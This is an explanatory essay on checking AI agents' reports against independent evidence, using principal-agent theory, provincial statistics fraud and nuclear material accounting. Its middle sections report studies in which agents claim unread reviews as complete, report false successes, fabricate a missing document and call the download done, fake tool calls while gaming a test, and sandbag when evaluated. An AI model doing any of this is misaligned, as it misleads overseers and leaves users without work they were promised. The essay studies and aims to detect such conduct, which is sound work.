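# Checking an AI agent's reported results against physical evidence that is hard to fake

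## Background: reports, outcomes and independent evidence

Checking a report against independent evidence means looking for traces that the reported work would have left in records somebody else keeps. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, described doing this over dinner with the American ambassador in March 2007, when he was Communist Party secretary of Liaoning province. He said that figures for GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces) were "man-made" and therefore unreliable, so he watched electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending instead. He explained that the cargo figure was fairly accurate because the railway charges by weight, and the lending figure because banks charge interest, while all other figures were "for reference only". This account comes from the embassy's confidential cable, reprinted in Scoop's *Cablegate*, so the quoted words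 are from a diplomat's summary of the conversation.

WikiLeaks released the cable in 2010 (Lim, *Analysts have long complained about fuzzy statistics from China*, 2024). The Economist then combined the three numbers into a "Li Keqiang index", one of many substitutes for Chinese GDP figures. *China's economic data is famously unreliable* (Gordon, 2025) quotes an analyst who says none of these substitutes has won general trust.

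Li received reports from the cities and counties he oversaw, and he also reported to Beijing, which was considering him for promotion. At the same dinner he said that the number of Liaoning households with no working member had fallen from 240,000 in 2005 to none. That may have been true, but the number came from his own administration, and the cable mentions no electricity or freight records that the ambassador could have used to check it.

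Liaoning's later history supports the general worry, but it cannot confirm what Li said about the figures of his own time. *Liaoning admits to falsifying data* (Wu, 2017) reports that the province's governor admitted in January 2017 that cities and counties had submitted false financial data from 2011 to 2014. According to the audit document he cited, the fraud had misled the central government's decisions. Fortune (2017) reported that fiscal revenue had been inflated by at least 20%. China's statistics bureau then cut its estimate of the province's GDP by over 20%, according to *Officials reveal falsification of statistical reporting in two Chinese provinces* (2017), a bulletin from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute.

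### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a principal gives work to an agent who knows things the principal does not and may want different things. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for another. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps and then writes up what it did. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), which explains the contract theory that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the economics prize, attributes the problem to a conflict of interests combined with actions that the principal cannot fully observe. A fixed salary would be enough if an employee always acted in both parties' interest, and a contract could simply specify the right actions if the employer could see every action.

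*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A gold miner can work hard or shirk, and the employer cannot see which. The mine yields $2,000 with probability ⅔ if the miner works hard and ⅓ if the miner shirks; otherwise it yields $500. Hard work takes effort, so the miner shirks on a fixed wage. The employer then pays the lowest possible wage, here zero, and expects a profit of ⅓ × 2,000 + ⅔ × 500 = $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the employer's expected profit to ⅔ × (2,000 − 100) + ⅓ × 500, or about $1,433.

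The bonus works because the employer can see the gold. If the employer must instead pay on the miner's word, long before anyone weighs any gold, the miner collects $100 by reporting a good find every time and has no reason to dig. The employer then expects 1,000 − 100 = $900, which is worse than offering no bonus.

Chinese local officials sometimes overreport local performance because their superiors evaluate and promote them on it, according to Dan Wang, an economist whom Lim quotes. Checking reports also costs money. Jensen and Meckling (1976) included in the cost of delegation the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on reassuring the principal, and whatever loss remains after both. On that accounting, independent evidence is worth buying only as long as it reduces the remaining loss by more than its price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies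 Jensen and Meckling's analysis to AI.

### Report, outcome, indicator, gap

We define four terms using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder, the agent, to insulate a loft. The *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to believe the agent, in this case the homeowner. A *report* is what the agent says it achieved, including any records it supplies itself, such as the builder's invoice and the photographs attached to it. The *outcome* is what the agent actually achieved, in this case the insulation, if any, that the builder installed. A *physical indicator* is a measurable trace that the outcome leaves in the world and that someone other than the agent records, such as the gas company's readings over the following winter.

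The *gap* is the difference between the reported outcome and the outcome that the indicators imply. Suppose a builder invoices for insulating a whole loft, which normally cuts a house's gas use by a fifth, but the meter shows a fall of only a twentieth. That implies the builder insulated about a quarter of the loft, unless something else raised gas use, such as a colder winter or somebody starting to work from home. *Spoofing* means making an indicator show an outcome that did not happen. A builder who leaves the loft bare and quietly turns down the thermostat has spoofed the gas meter, even though its reading is correct.

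Liaoning reported growth of 12.8% for 2006, while its electricity consumption rose by 10%. Electricity use need not rise one for one with output, so the 2.8-point difference alone doesn't show that the province exaggerated. An overseer first has to know how electricity use and output normally move together.

An agent can also make a false report without lying. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the user's pull request (the formal proposal to add the changes to the project) drew on a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the code, and the agent had uploaded its work somewhere else. The delivery was therefore unfinished, which a check of the pull request would have revealed.

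### Goodhart's law

Rewarding a number also changes how reliable it is as evidence. In a 1975 paper quoted by Central Banking, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If schools pay teachers by test scores, for example, teachers may neglect whatever the tests leave out, and a rise in scores no longer indicates a rise in education. How bad this gets depends on the errors in the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses what happens when someone selects increasingly hard for a high measure M, which differs from the true goal G by a discrepancy ξ. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, a very high score still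 tends to mean real achievement. As extreme discrepancies become more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero and selection becomes useless. Beyond that point the correlation turns negative, and pushing M higher lowers the expected value of G. Selection is therefore riskiest when the measure can be wrong by an enormous amount, as a figure that the agent types in itself can be.

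Goodhart's law applies to indicators as much as to reports. Li's three numbers were probably informative partly because nobody in Liaoning was promoted based on them.

### Why physical traces, and how physical

Electricity use and freight are appealing as evidence of output because increasing them usually requires much of the work of real production. A province's reported output can be raised by a tenth by typing a different number. Raising its rail cargo by a tenth without producing more means loading wagons with something and paying the railway by weight, which already costs a good part of what real production would.

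"Physical" is a matter of degree, however, and one of Li's own indicators, bank lending, was not physical at all. It consists of ledger entries, but it was a useful indicator because the bank keeps the ledger and, since it charges interest, has its own reasons to keep it correctly. A customer's database of deliveries received is useful for a similar reason. It consists of data, just like an AI agent's report, but the agent has no permission to write to it. A weight sensor on a warehouse floor may deserve less trust than either if its readings pass through software that the agent administers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls an agent's success verifiable when evidence outside the model's own narrative can establish it, and warns against merely asking the same model whether it succeeded.

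Denying an agent write access to a ledger is not quite enough, because the agent may still be able to cause entries in it. The city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $416 million) this way, according to official findings described in Wei's *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (2026). The city put values on 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had originally received free. The companies paid "land allocation fees" to the finance department, which booked them as revenue and sent the money back as compensation for expropriated land. One plot went through as many as 18 transactions. The payments were real, so someone who checked only the incoming money would have found nothing wrong. To detect the fraud, they would also have had to trace the outgoing money.

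### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

An AI agent has knowledge that its overseer lacks. Rauba and colleagues list text that the agent has processed during a task and its overseer has not, internal parameters that nobody can easily interpret, and reasoning that the overseer sees selectively or not at all. The agent's training may also have rewarded the report over the outcome, since a grader can reward only what it detects. These problems matter more for some tasks than for others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which are easy to check and require little trust, with open-ended research, which takes expensive labour to check. Indirect evidence adds little where an overseer can easily inspect the outcome itself.

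In some respects, the overseer of an AI agent is much better placed than a finance ministry. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files containing planted defects. They had confirmed that a model given only the relevant files would find each defect. They ran each task 20 times per model, whereas a statistics office cannot rerun the year 2006 in Liaoning. Because they recorded every action the agents took, they could compare the claim "I read everything" with the list of files whose contents had actually reached the agent, without guessing at anyone's intentions. When some files had not reached the agent, four reports in five were misleading.

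These advantages have limits. A log can establish whether an agent read a file because it records the whole action. When an agent orders flour from a supplier, however, the log contains the order and perhaps a confirmation, but doesn't show whether the flour arrived. Tasks with known answers are also less useful if the agent can recognise them. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed.

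It is harder to identify a motive for misreporting in an AI agent than in an official. Wang points out in Gordon's article that provincial officials have an incentive to report too much because they want promotion, while businesses have an incentive to report too little because of taxes. An economist therefore knows which direction of error to expect. Researchers disagree on whether AI agents have a motive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an AI agent has no interests of its own and goes wrong because it optimises the objective as written. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", but note experiments that suggest otherwise. Rauba and colleagues take such experiments as evidence that agents do acquire goals of their own, though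 much of what they cite comes from simulated settings built to create a conflict.

An overseer can start checking without knowing the agent's motive. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that in economic theory, competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, because an agent that shares the principal's aims can still go wrong if the two have different information. But motive matters a great deal when choosing evidence. A careless agent that misreports a delivery has no reason to tamper with the scale at the loading dock. An agent that is trying to look successful might tamper with it, so the overseer needs indicators that would stay reliable despite the attempt.

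Another difference is that AI agents may be copies of one model, while Liaoning's cities and counties had different officials, with different habits and rivalries. A company may use one copy to do the work, a second to review it and a third to summarise the review. Suppose a reviewer misses one false claim in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated both miss a false claim one time in a hundred. If they are copies that make mistakes on the same cases, they both miss it nearly one time in ten, and the second review catches almost nothing that the first missed. Zhu and Cai list such correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems.

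Finally, an AI agent can forge documents very easily. According to the audit document on Liaoning, the deception there "lasted a long time and involved many people", any of whom might have talked. A language model needs no accomplice, and in minutes it can write a thousand invoices that agree with one another, along with matching delivery notes and plausible correspondence. Paperwork used to count as evidence partly because it was tedious to fake, so it loses most of its value as evidence when it comes from the agent.

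No established field connects economists' work on checking states and firms with the study of AI agents' reports. Rauba and colleagues argue for bringing principal-agent theory into AI, but mainly to design incentives. The theory's results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, and few of its models include an agent that reasons better than its principal. Researchers therefore still need to test whether methods for checking governments work on AI agents. They could do this without much difficulty by giving agents tasks whose outcomes the overseer can establish directly, collecting the physical indicators as well, and seeing whether large gaps between the reports and the indicators identify the false reports.

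## How often AI agents misreport results, and which checks catch it

An overseer deciding how much checking to do needs to know how likely it is that a report of success is false. That depends on the share of tasks the agent fails, f, and the share of those failures it reports as successes, h. If the agent also reports all its real successes, the fraction of its success reports that are false is fh / (1 − f + fh). If it fails a fifth of its tasks and reports half of those failures as successes, one in nine of its success reports is false. On easier work, where it fails one task in fifty but still reports half of its failures as successes, only about one in a hundred is false.

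Several studies from 2026 measured something close to h, using two different standards. Some compared the agent's report with its activity record. An *overclaim* is a report of work that this record shows the agent did not do, as when a builder claims to have inspected every joist but the doorbell camera shows a ten-minute visit. Other studies compared the report with the outcome. *False success* is a claim of completion that the state of the system or the world contradicts, as when the builder bills for insulating a loft that is still bare. A check for false success would miss the builder's overclaim if he skipped the inspection but still insulated the loft well.

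### Reviews that left files unread

The most detailed evidence on overclaims comes from OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' set of file-review tasks with planted defects. Three of its five tasks concern code: a security audit, a review of infrastructure settings and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two ask the agent to vet 240 mathematical proofs and to plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model can take in all the material for a task at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

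The researchers counted a file as read if the output of any tool the agent used, such as a file viewer or a search, included at least one line found in none of the task's other files. One such line was enough for a file of a thousand lines, though seeing a file's name in a folder listing did not count. Even by this generous definition, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unread files. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, agents explicitly claimed that 409 were complete, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, a total of 622 reports, or 80.4% of incomplete reviews. Applying that label doesn't require judging intent, because a claim to have read all 240 proofs is false if one of them never reached the agent. Counting silence is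 also fair, because the instructions asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

Models misled their readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews, but it never just stayed silent about a gap. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in another 66%. A test that counted only explicit falsehoods would rank Grok-4.6 well above Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 misled readers more often.

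In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it read every file. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since agents skipped files more often in some tasks than in others and some defects were harder to spot. More directly, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of those whose evidence they had not. An overseer can therefore check a review by planting defects, because an agent that reports one has almost certainly read the lines that contain it.

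These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus.

In a second experiment, six of the models had to use subagents (further agents that take on part of the work) in 600 runs and were forbidden to use them in another 600. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but raised the share of incomplete reviews that misled from 80.7% to 93.8%. Someone who only receives the reports would still be better off, because the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183.

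### Refunds that are missing from the database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with database records in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. A program plays a customer who wants to change a flight, return a purchase or fix a phone. At the end of each run, the benchmark compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. Agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, using lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" for claimed success and "I cannot" for admitted failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 admitted failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels matched the phrase-list labels for 91.5% of the 200 failures checked.

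False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. It made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. Advani offers independent checking as a hypothesis for the difference, and if it is the cause, letting customers check would be a very effective safeguard. The 3% is only 15 cases from a single domain, though, and the telecom tasks differ in other ways. They involve fixing phones rather than issuing refunds, and a phrase list that includes "refunded" may suit refunds better.

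The other half of the study used AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for payments, email and music and then record "success" or "fail" in a database, so their reports don't need interpreting. Among 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents recorded "success" in 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all more than two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

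Putting the counts from OverclaimBench and tau2-bench into the formula gives the following chances that a report that doesn't admit failure is false. For OverclaimBench, "failed" means the agent left files unread. The tau2-bench figures count unclear closing messages as admissions, so the true chances may be somewhat higher.

| Setting | Runs that failed (f) | Failures not admitted (h) | False share of the other reports |
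|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench, twelve models | 68% | 80% | 63% |
| OverclaimBench, subagents forbidden | 57% | 81% | 52% |
| OverclaimBench, subagents required | 33% | 94% | 31% |
| tau2-bench, airline and retail | 22% | 47% | 12% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |

The rates at which agents misreport results and checks catch them vary so widely that an overseer should estimate both from a sample of the work in question rather than from a benchmark.

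### Broken tools, real coding sessions and research papers

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, mostly from 2025, on 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle that made failure nearly certain, such as a broken file reader or a request to download and analyse a document that doesn't exist. They call it "upward deception" when a subordinate conceals a failure from a superior. When the file reader was broken, the models answered without reporting the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When the document didn't exist, in 45% of tasks they wrote it themselves and saved it as if they had downloaded it, although GPT-5 never did. Adding a dedicated tool for reporting failure cut unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% with the broken reader, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

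*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions, which contain fewer engineered obstacles, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). That figure counts a report with one small mistake the same as a report of work that never happened. It also can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on described the previous version.

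Agent-written research papers did worst. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents by having them write follow-up papers on 15 open problems, nearly all from scientists at American national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. Breaking a single condition was enough to fail, but 104 would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the conditions. In 90 papers the text disagreed with the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

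The newest models did much better. False claims of completed work appeared in 11 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers but only 2 of Opus 5.5's. GPT-6-Astra had one such paper, and 11 of its 15 passed the whole integrity check, but GPT-6-Astra also did the grading. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, compared with GPT-6-Astra's 6. Both graders gave OpenAI's agents the best results as a group, so that finding is more reliable than any particular pass rate.

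### What developers report about their own models

In one test, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results come from a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026) of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5, a document in which the developer publishes test results for a new model.

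Yet Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so we can't take 4.6% as the chance that it conceals a failure of any kind. A likely reason for the difference is that a failing test appears in the text the model has to summarise, whereas an unread file doesn't, so the model has to keep track of what it hasn't done. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and Smyth and colleagues found that 93.6% of the incomplete reviews these models wrote were misleading.

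### Error, omission and deception

A report can give a false impression because of an honest error, an omission or an attempt to deceive. Omissions are easy to tell from explicit false claims because the difference is in the report's text. Telling error from deception is much harder, because an activity log records what the agent received and did, but not what it was trying to achieve.

The evidence from the research papers leans towards error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 that lacked support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and the other six were nowhere in the files. One paper, for example, presented a standard deviation as an error rate, and another presented a single run's result as the average of three. However, a misplaced number can also make the agent's results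 look better. Careless copying should make them look worse about as often, so counting how many mistakes help the results and how many hurt them would be a good test of carelessness.

Smyth and colleagues noticed something similar in the proof-review task. Agents that approved a faulty proof often restated the faulty step in its correct form and said they had checked the argument line by line. The agents may have recognised a familiar proof and filled in the usual step.

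The fabricated downloads look more like deception. Guo and colleagues note that, according to the log, the agent often recognises the obstacle before it writes the missing document itself and reports success. This is hard to explain as a mistake, because the agent had the information it needed to report honestly, but it doesn't show that the agent had a settled aim of misleading anyone. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete and that agents treat tool errors as minor observations.

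### Checks that read the transcript

One way to check thousands of reports is to have another model read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five models and five prompts. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Giving the judges a full specification of what the agent should have done didn't help. Confident wording misled them so badly that they rated honest admissions of failure as more suspicious than false claims of success. Training agents on these verdicts would therefore reward false claims.

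Simple statistical classifiers, which learn from labelled examples which words and word pairs go with false success, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. The best judge scored 0.64. AUROC is the better way to compare them because it does not depend on how common false successes are in each sample. Advani also reports that if each method flags a tenth of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test sample and about 45% of the judge's, and flagging a tenth of the judge's sample could catch at most 22% of them.

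The classifiers' own weakness is that they learn how false claims of success are worded. Their score fell below 0.70 when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

A newer model with a better procedure performs much better than Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini. The detector in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and compare it with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. However, these results were scored against the judgments of human annotators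 who used the same records, whereas Advani could check against a database. If a record is wrong, the annotators and the detector may both accept a claim that matches it.

A check's accuracy also depends on what it looks for in the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a check that only searched the agent's files for the reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, since most of them were genuine numbers reported in the wrong place. An AI verifier accepted 19 of the 53. A rule-based program that also required the surrounding words to match accepted only 7, but it left about two thirds of the sound numbers unconfirmed. An overseer who treated "unconfirmed" as "false" would therefore usually accuse the agent wrongly.

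### Checking the final state

For work done wholly on computers, checking the final state is usually better than reading the agent's account more closely. The overseer should set a condition beforehand and check it against records that are held by another party and that the agent can't edit. Suppose an airline's agent has to refund a customer $686. Before it starts, the overseer writes down that the card processor's records must show one refund of $686 to that customer, and that no other booking may change. Afterwards, a program that the overseer controls queries the processor and the booking system. The agent can request a refund but can't edit the processor's records, and the check doesn't use its closing message.

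The condition has to specify exactly which state to check. In the deployment case, a check that the new version was running and healthy would have failed, while a check that production was healthy would have passed because the old version was healthy.

Agents can also tamper with logs, so it matters who holds them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. AI verifiers can accept altered evidence, so having one check such a transcript doesn't solve the problem.

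Deciding on the condition beforehand prevents the agent from checking its work against whatever it happened to do. In one research project that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the schedule. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. A checker built from the original plan would have reported 41 of 45.

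An agent can reach the correct final state without following the right procedure. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that a similar customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. Where the procedure matters, the condition has to cover it too, for instance by requiring an identity check time-stamped before the refund. A file review doesn't change a database, so its overseer has to rely on planted defects and on a log the agent can't access.

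The rule also assumes that the outcome is itself data, which is true of a refund but not of flour delivered to an AI-run shop.

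## Working out what must be physically true if the claim is true

Suppose an AI agent that runs a bakery reports that 500 kilograms of flour arrived on Monday. If so, twenty 25-kilogram sacks should be in the storeroom, unless the bakers have already used some. The bakery should have paid the miller about $400 or still owe that amount. A driver should have made the delivery, and there should be a pallet and some torn plastic wrapping by the back door.

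The first step in checking a physical claim is to list what must be true if the claim is true, including inputs used up, outputs that exist, by-products left behind and other people affected. Each entry needs an expected amount, a tolerance and a date by which the trace should appear. The tolerance has to allow for measurement error, such as a scale that reads a kilogram low, and for ordinary variation, such as sacks that a miller packed slightly light. By-products are worth listing because someone who invents a delivery and remembers to produce an invoice may still forget the rubbish that a real delivery would have left.

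Some entries matter much more than others. If the sacks are missing and nobody has baked anything, the claim is almost certainly false, but a driver who doesn't recall the delivery may just have a bad memory. A trace supports the claim only if little else would have produced it. The $400 payment is weak evidence, since the bakery might also have paid for flour that never came. It is best to decide how much each entry should count before looking at any evidence, because an overseer who looks first will nearly always find something that fits.

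### Rewriting a vague claim

An overseer can't list what must be physically true if "production improved", because the phrase could mean more units, fewer defects or lower costs. An agent that can choose the meaning afterwards can pick whichever measure improved. The overseer has to find out what the factory made, how much of it, between which dates and compared with what. A claim specific enough to check is "the factory built 10,000 heat pumps in March, up from 8,000 in February, and shipped them all to customers".

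Even then, "built" and "shipped" need definitions. A pump might count as built when it leaves the assembly line, or only after it passes a pressure test. Moving pumps to the company's own warehouse shouldn't count as shipping them to customers. If "improved" meant fewer defects, the list would instead include fewer rejected pumps in the scrap, fewer spare parts sent out and fewer repair visits. The new wording is still too vague if no possible observation would count against it.

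### A factory that reports 10,000 heat pumps

Suppose an AI agent runs this factory and reports the 10,000 pumps. The numbers here are invented, but a real overseer could take them from the product's design and past months. Each pump contains 45 kilograms of steel, and cutting its panels leaves another 5 kilograms of scrap, so 10,000 pumps use 500 tonnes. The factory uses 150 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a month even if it builds nothing, plus 60 kilowatt-hours per pump, for a total of 750 MWh. A crated pump weighs 120 kilograms. Customers pay $2,000 on average within three months, and 60% of buyers register the warranty with an outside insurer within six months.

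| Trace | Who records it | Expected for 10,000 pumps | Normal range | If there were 9,500 | If there were 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel used | Steel supplier, plus a stock count | 500 tonnes | 470–530 | 475 | 350 |
| Electricity | Power company | 750 MWh | 690–810 | 720 | 570 |
| Freight | Haulage firms | 1,200 tonnes | 1,175–1,225 | 1,140 | 840 |
| Customer payments | Bank | $20m | $18m–22m | $19m | $14m |
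| Warranty registrations | Insurer | 6,000 | 5,000–7,000 | 5,700 | 4,200 |

If the factory built and shipped only 7,000 pumps, every figure would fall outside its normal range, but at 9,500 only the freight figure would. The overseer can therefore tell in advance that warranty registrations will never reveal a 5% exaggeration, however carefully the insurer counts them. Several small shortfalls together can still be strong evidence, depending on whether their errors are related.

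An estimate of how many pumps were built has to exclude the fixed 150 MWh from the electricity bill. If the bill is for 450 MWh, only 300 MWh went into building pumps, which is enough for 5,000. Using the whole bill, which is 60% of the expected amount, would wrongly suggest 6,000.

The steel supply limits how many pumps the factory could have built. If the factory started March with 200 tonnes and received 150, it could have built at most 7,000 pumps, which would contradict the report no matter how many invoices the agent produced. Receiving plenty of steel wouldn't prove the report true, because the factory might have resold it. Parts that the factory buys and uses once per pump, such as compressors, give a more precise limit because people can count them exactly.

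Which evidence falls short also matters. If freight is normal but electricity use is far too low, the factory may have shipped pumps it built in earlier months, in which case "shipped" is true but "built" is false. If freight is normal but few buyers register warranties, the pumps may be sitting in distributors' warehouses, which doesn't contradict the report. A lack of payments in the first month doesn't contradict it either, since customers have three months to pay.

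### Material balance

Working out how much steel the factory used required its stocks as well as its deliveries. Nuclear inspectors have developed this kind of accounting further than almost anyone, because they need to know whether a country has taken material from a civilian plant to make a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, calls the result "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

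MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Shipments" here means everything that leaves the plant, including waste. Suppose the heat pump factory starts with 200 tonnes of steel, receives 450, sends out 450 in pumps and sells 50 as scrap. It should have 150 tonnes left. If a count finds 140, 10 tonnes are unaccounted for.

Theft makes MUF positive, but exaggerated production can make it negative. If the factory received 450 tonnes but built only 7,000 pumps, it used 350 tonnes and still has 300. The agent's books, which assume 10,000 pumps, show only 150. An overseer should therefore investigate surpluses as well as shortages. The agent could avoid a surplus by ordering less steel than it reports, but the supplier's records would show the smaller order.

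Someone other than the agent should also weigh the scrap. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries such as discarded waste that an operator could adjust, if nobody verifies them, to get whatever balance it wants.

For things that people can count, such as compressors or sealed fuel rods, MUF should be exactly zero. For powders and liquids it almost never is, because every measurement has some error. If the errors in the four terms are independent, the standard error of MUF is

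σ(MUF) = √(σ(opening)² + σ(receipts)² + σ(shipments)² + σ(closing)²)

Inspectors typically raise an alarm when MUF is more than two or three standard errors from zero. If nothing is missing and the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of two standard errors gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. A threshold of three reduces this to about 0.3%, but allows larger thefts to go undetected.

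### How a 1% error can hide thirty bombs

The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly enough that it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It also expects a standard error of about 1% when a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel closes its material balance. At a large plant, that is not nearly accurate enough to detect 8 missing kilograms.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a calculation about Japan's Rokkasho plant that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990. At full capacity, the plant would handle about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. A standard error of one percent would be 75 kilograms, which is more than nine significant quantities.

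To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors looking for losses would set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 123 kilograms. But a theft of exactly 123 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. That gives Miller's figure:

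3.29 × 1% × 7,500 kg ≈ 246 kg

This is over 30 significant quantities. Someone who took just one would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

Taking stock more often helps because less plutonium passes through between counts. If the same 1% error applied to a monthly balance, the detectable loss would fall to about 20 kilograms. That is still two and a half significant quantities, and a thief could take a smaller amount every month. Repeating measurements also doesn't reduce systematic error, since a scale that always reads 1% low will be as wrong on the thousandth batch as on the first.

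Rokkasho, the plant these figures describe, is not yet in full operation because its completion has been delayed repeatedly, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). But smaller plants have had the same problem accounting for plutonium. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Lyman reports that powder had stuck to the equipment, and that the instrument for measuring it in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kilograms. Even if all the missing plutonium was dust, the measurements could not rule out a theft of 8 kilograms. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment to bring the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kilograms.

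Material accounting can also find problems that nobody was looking for. In 2005 a broken pipe at Britain's Thorp plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first sign of trouble came from the department that kept the plutonium accounts. By then the leak had been going on for about eight months.

### What inspectors add to the accounts

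Because weighing is inconclusive, inspectors also use evidence that doesn't get worse as the plant gets bigger. They put seals on containers and doors. Some seals have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs each time someone opens it. Cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything, so inspectors measure the contents again, but only for the containers in doubt.

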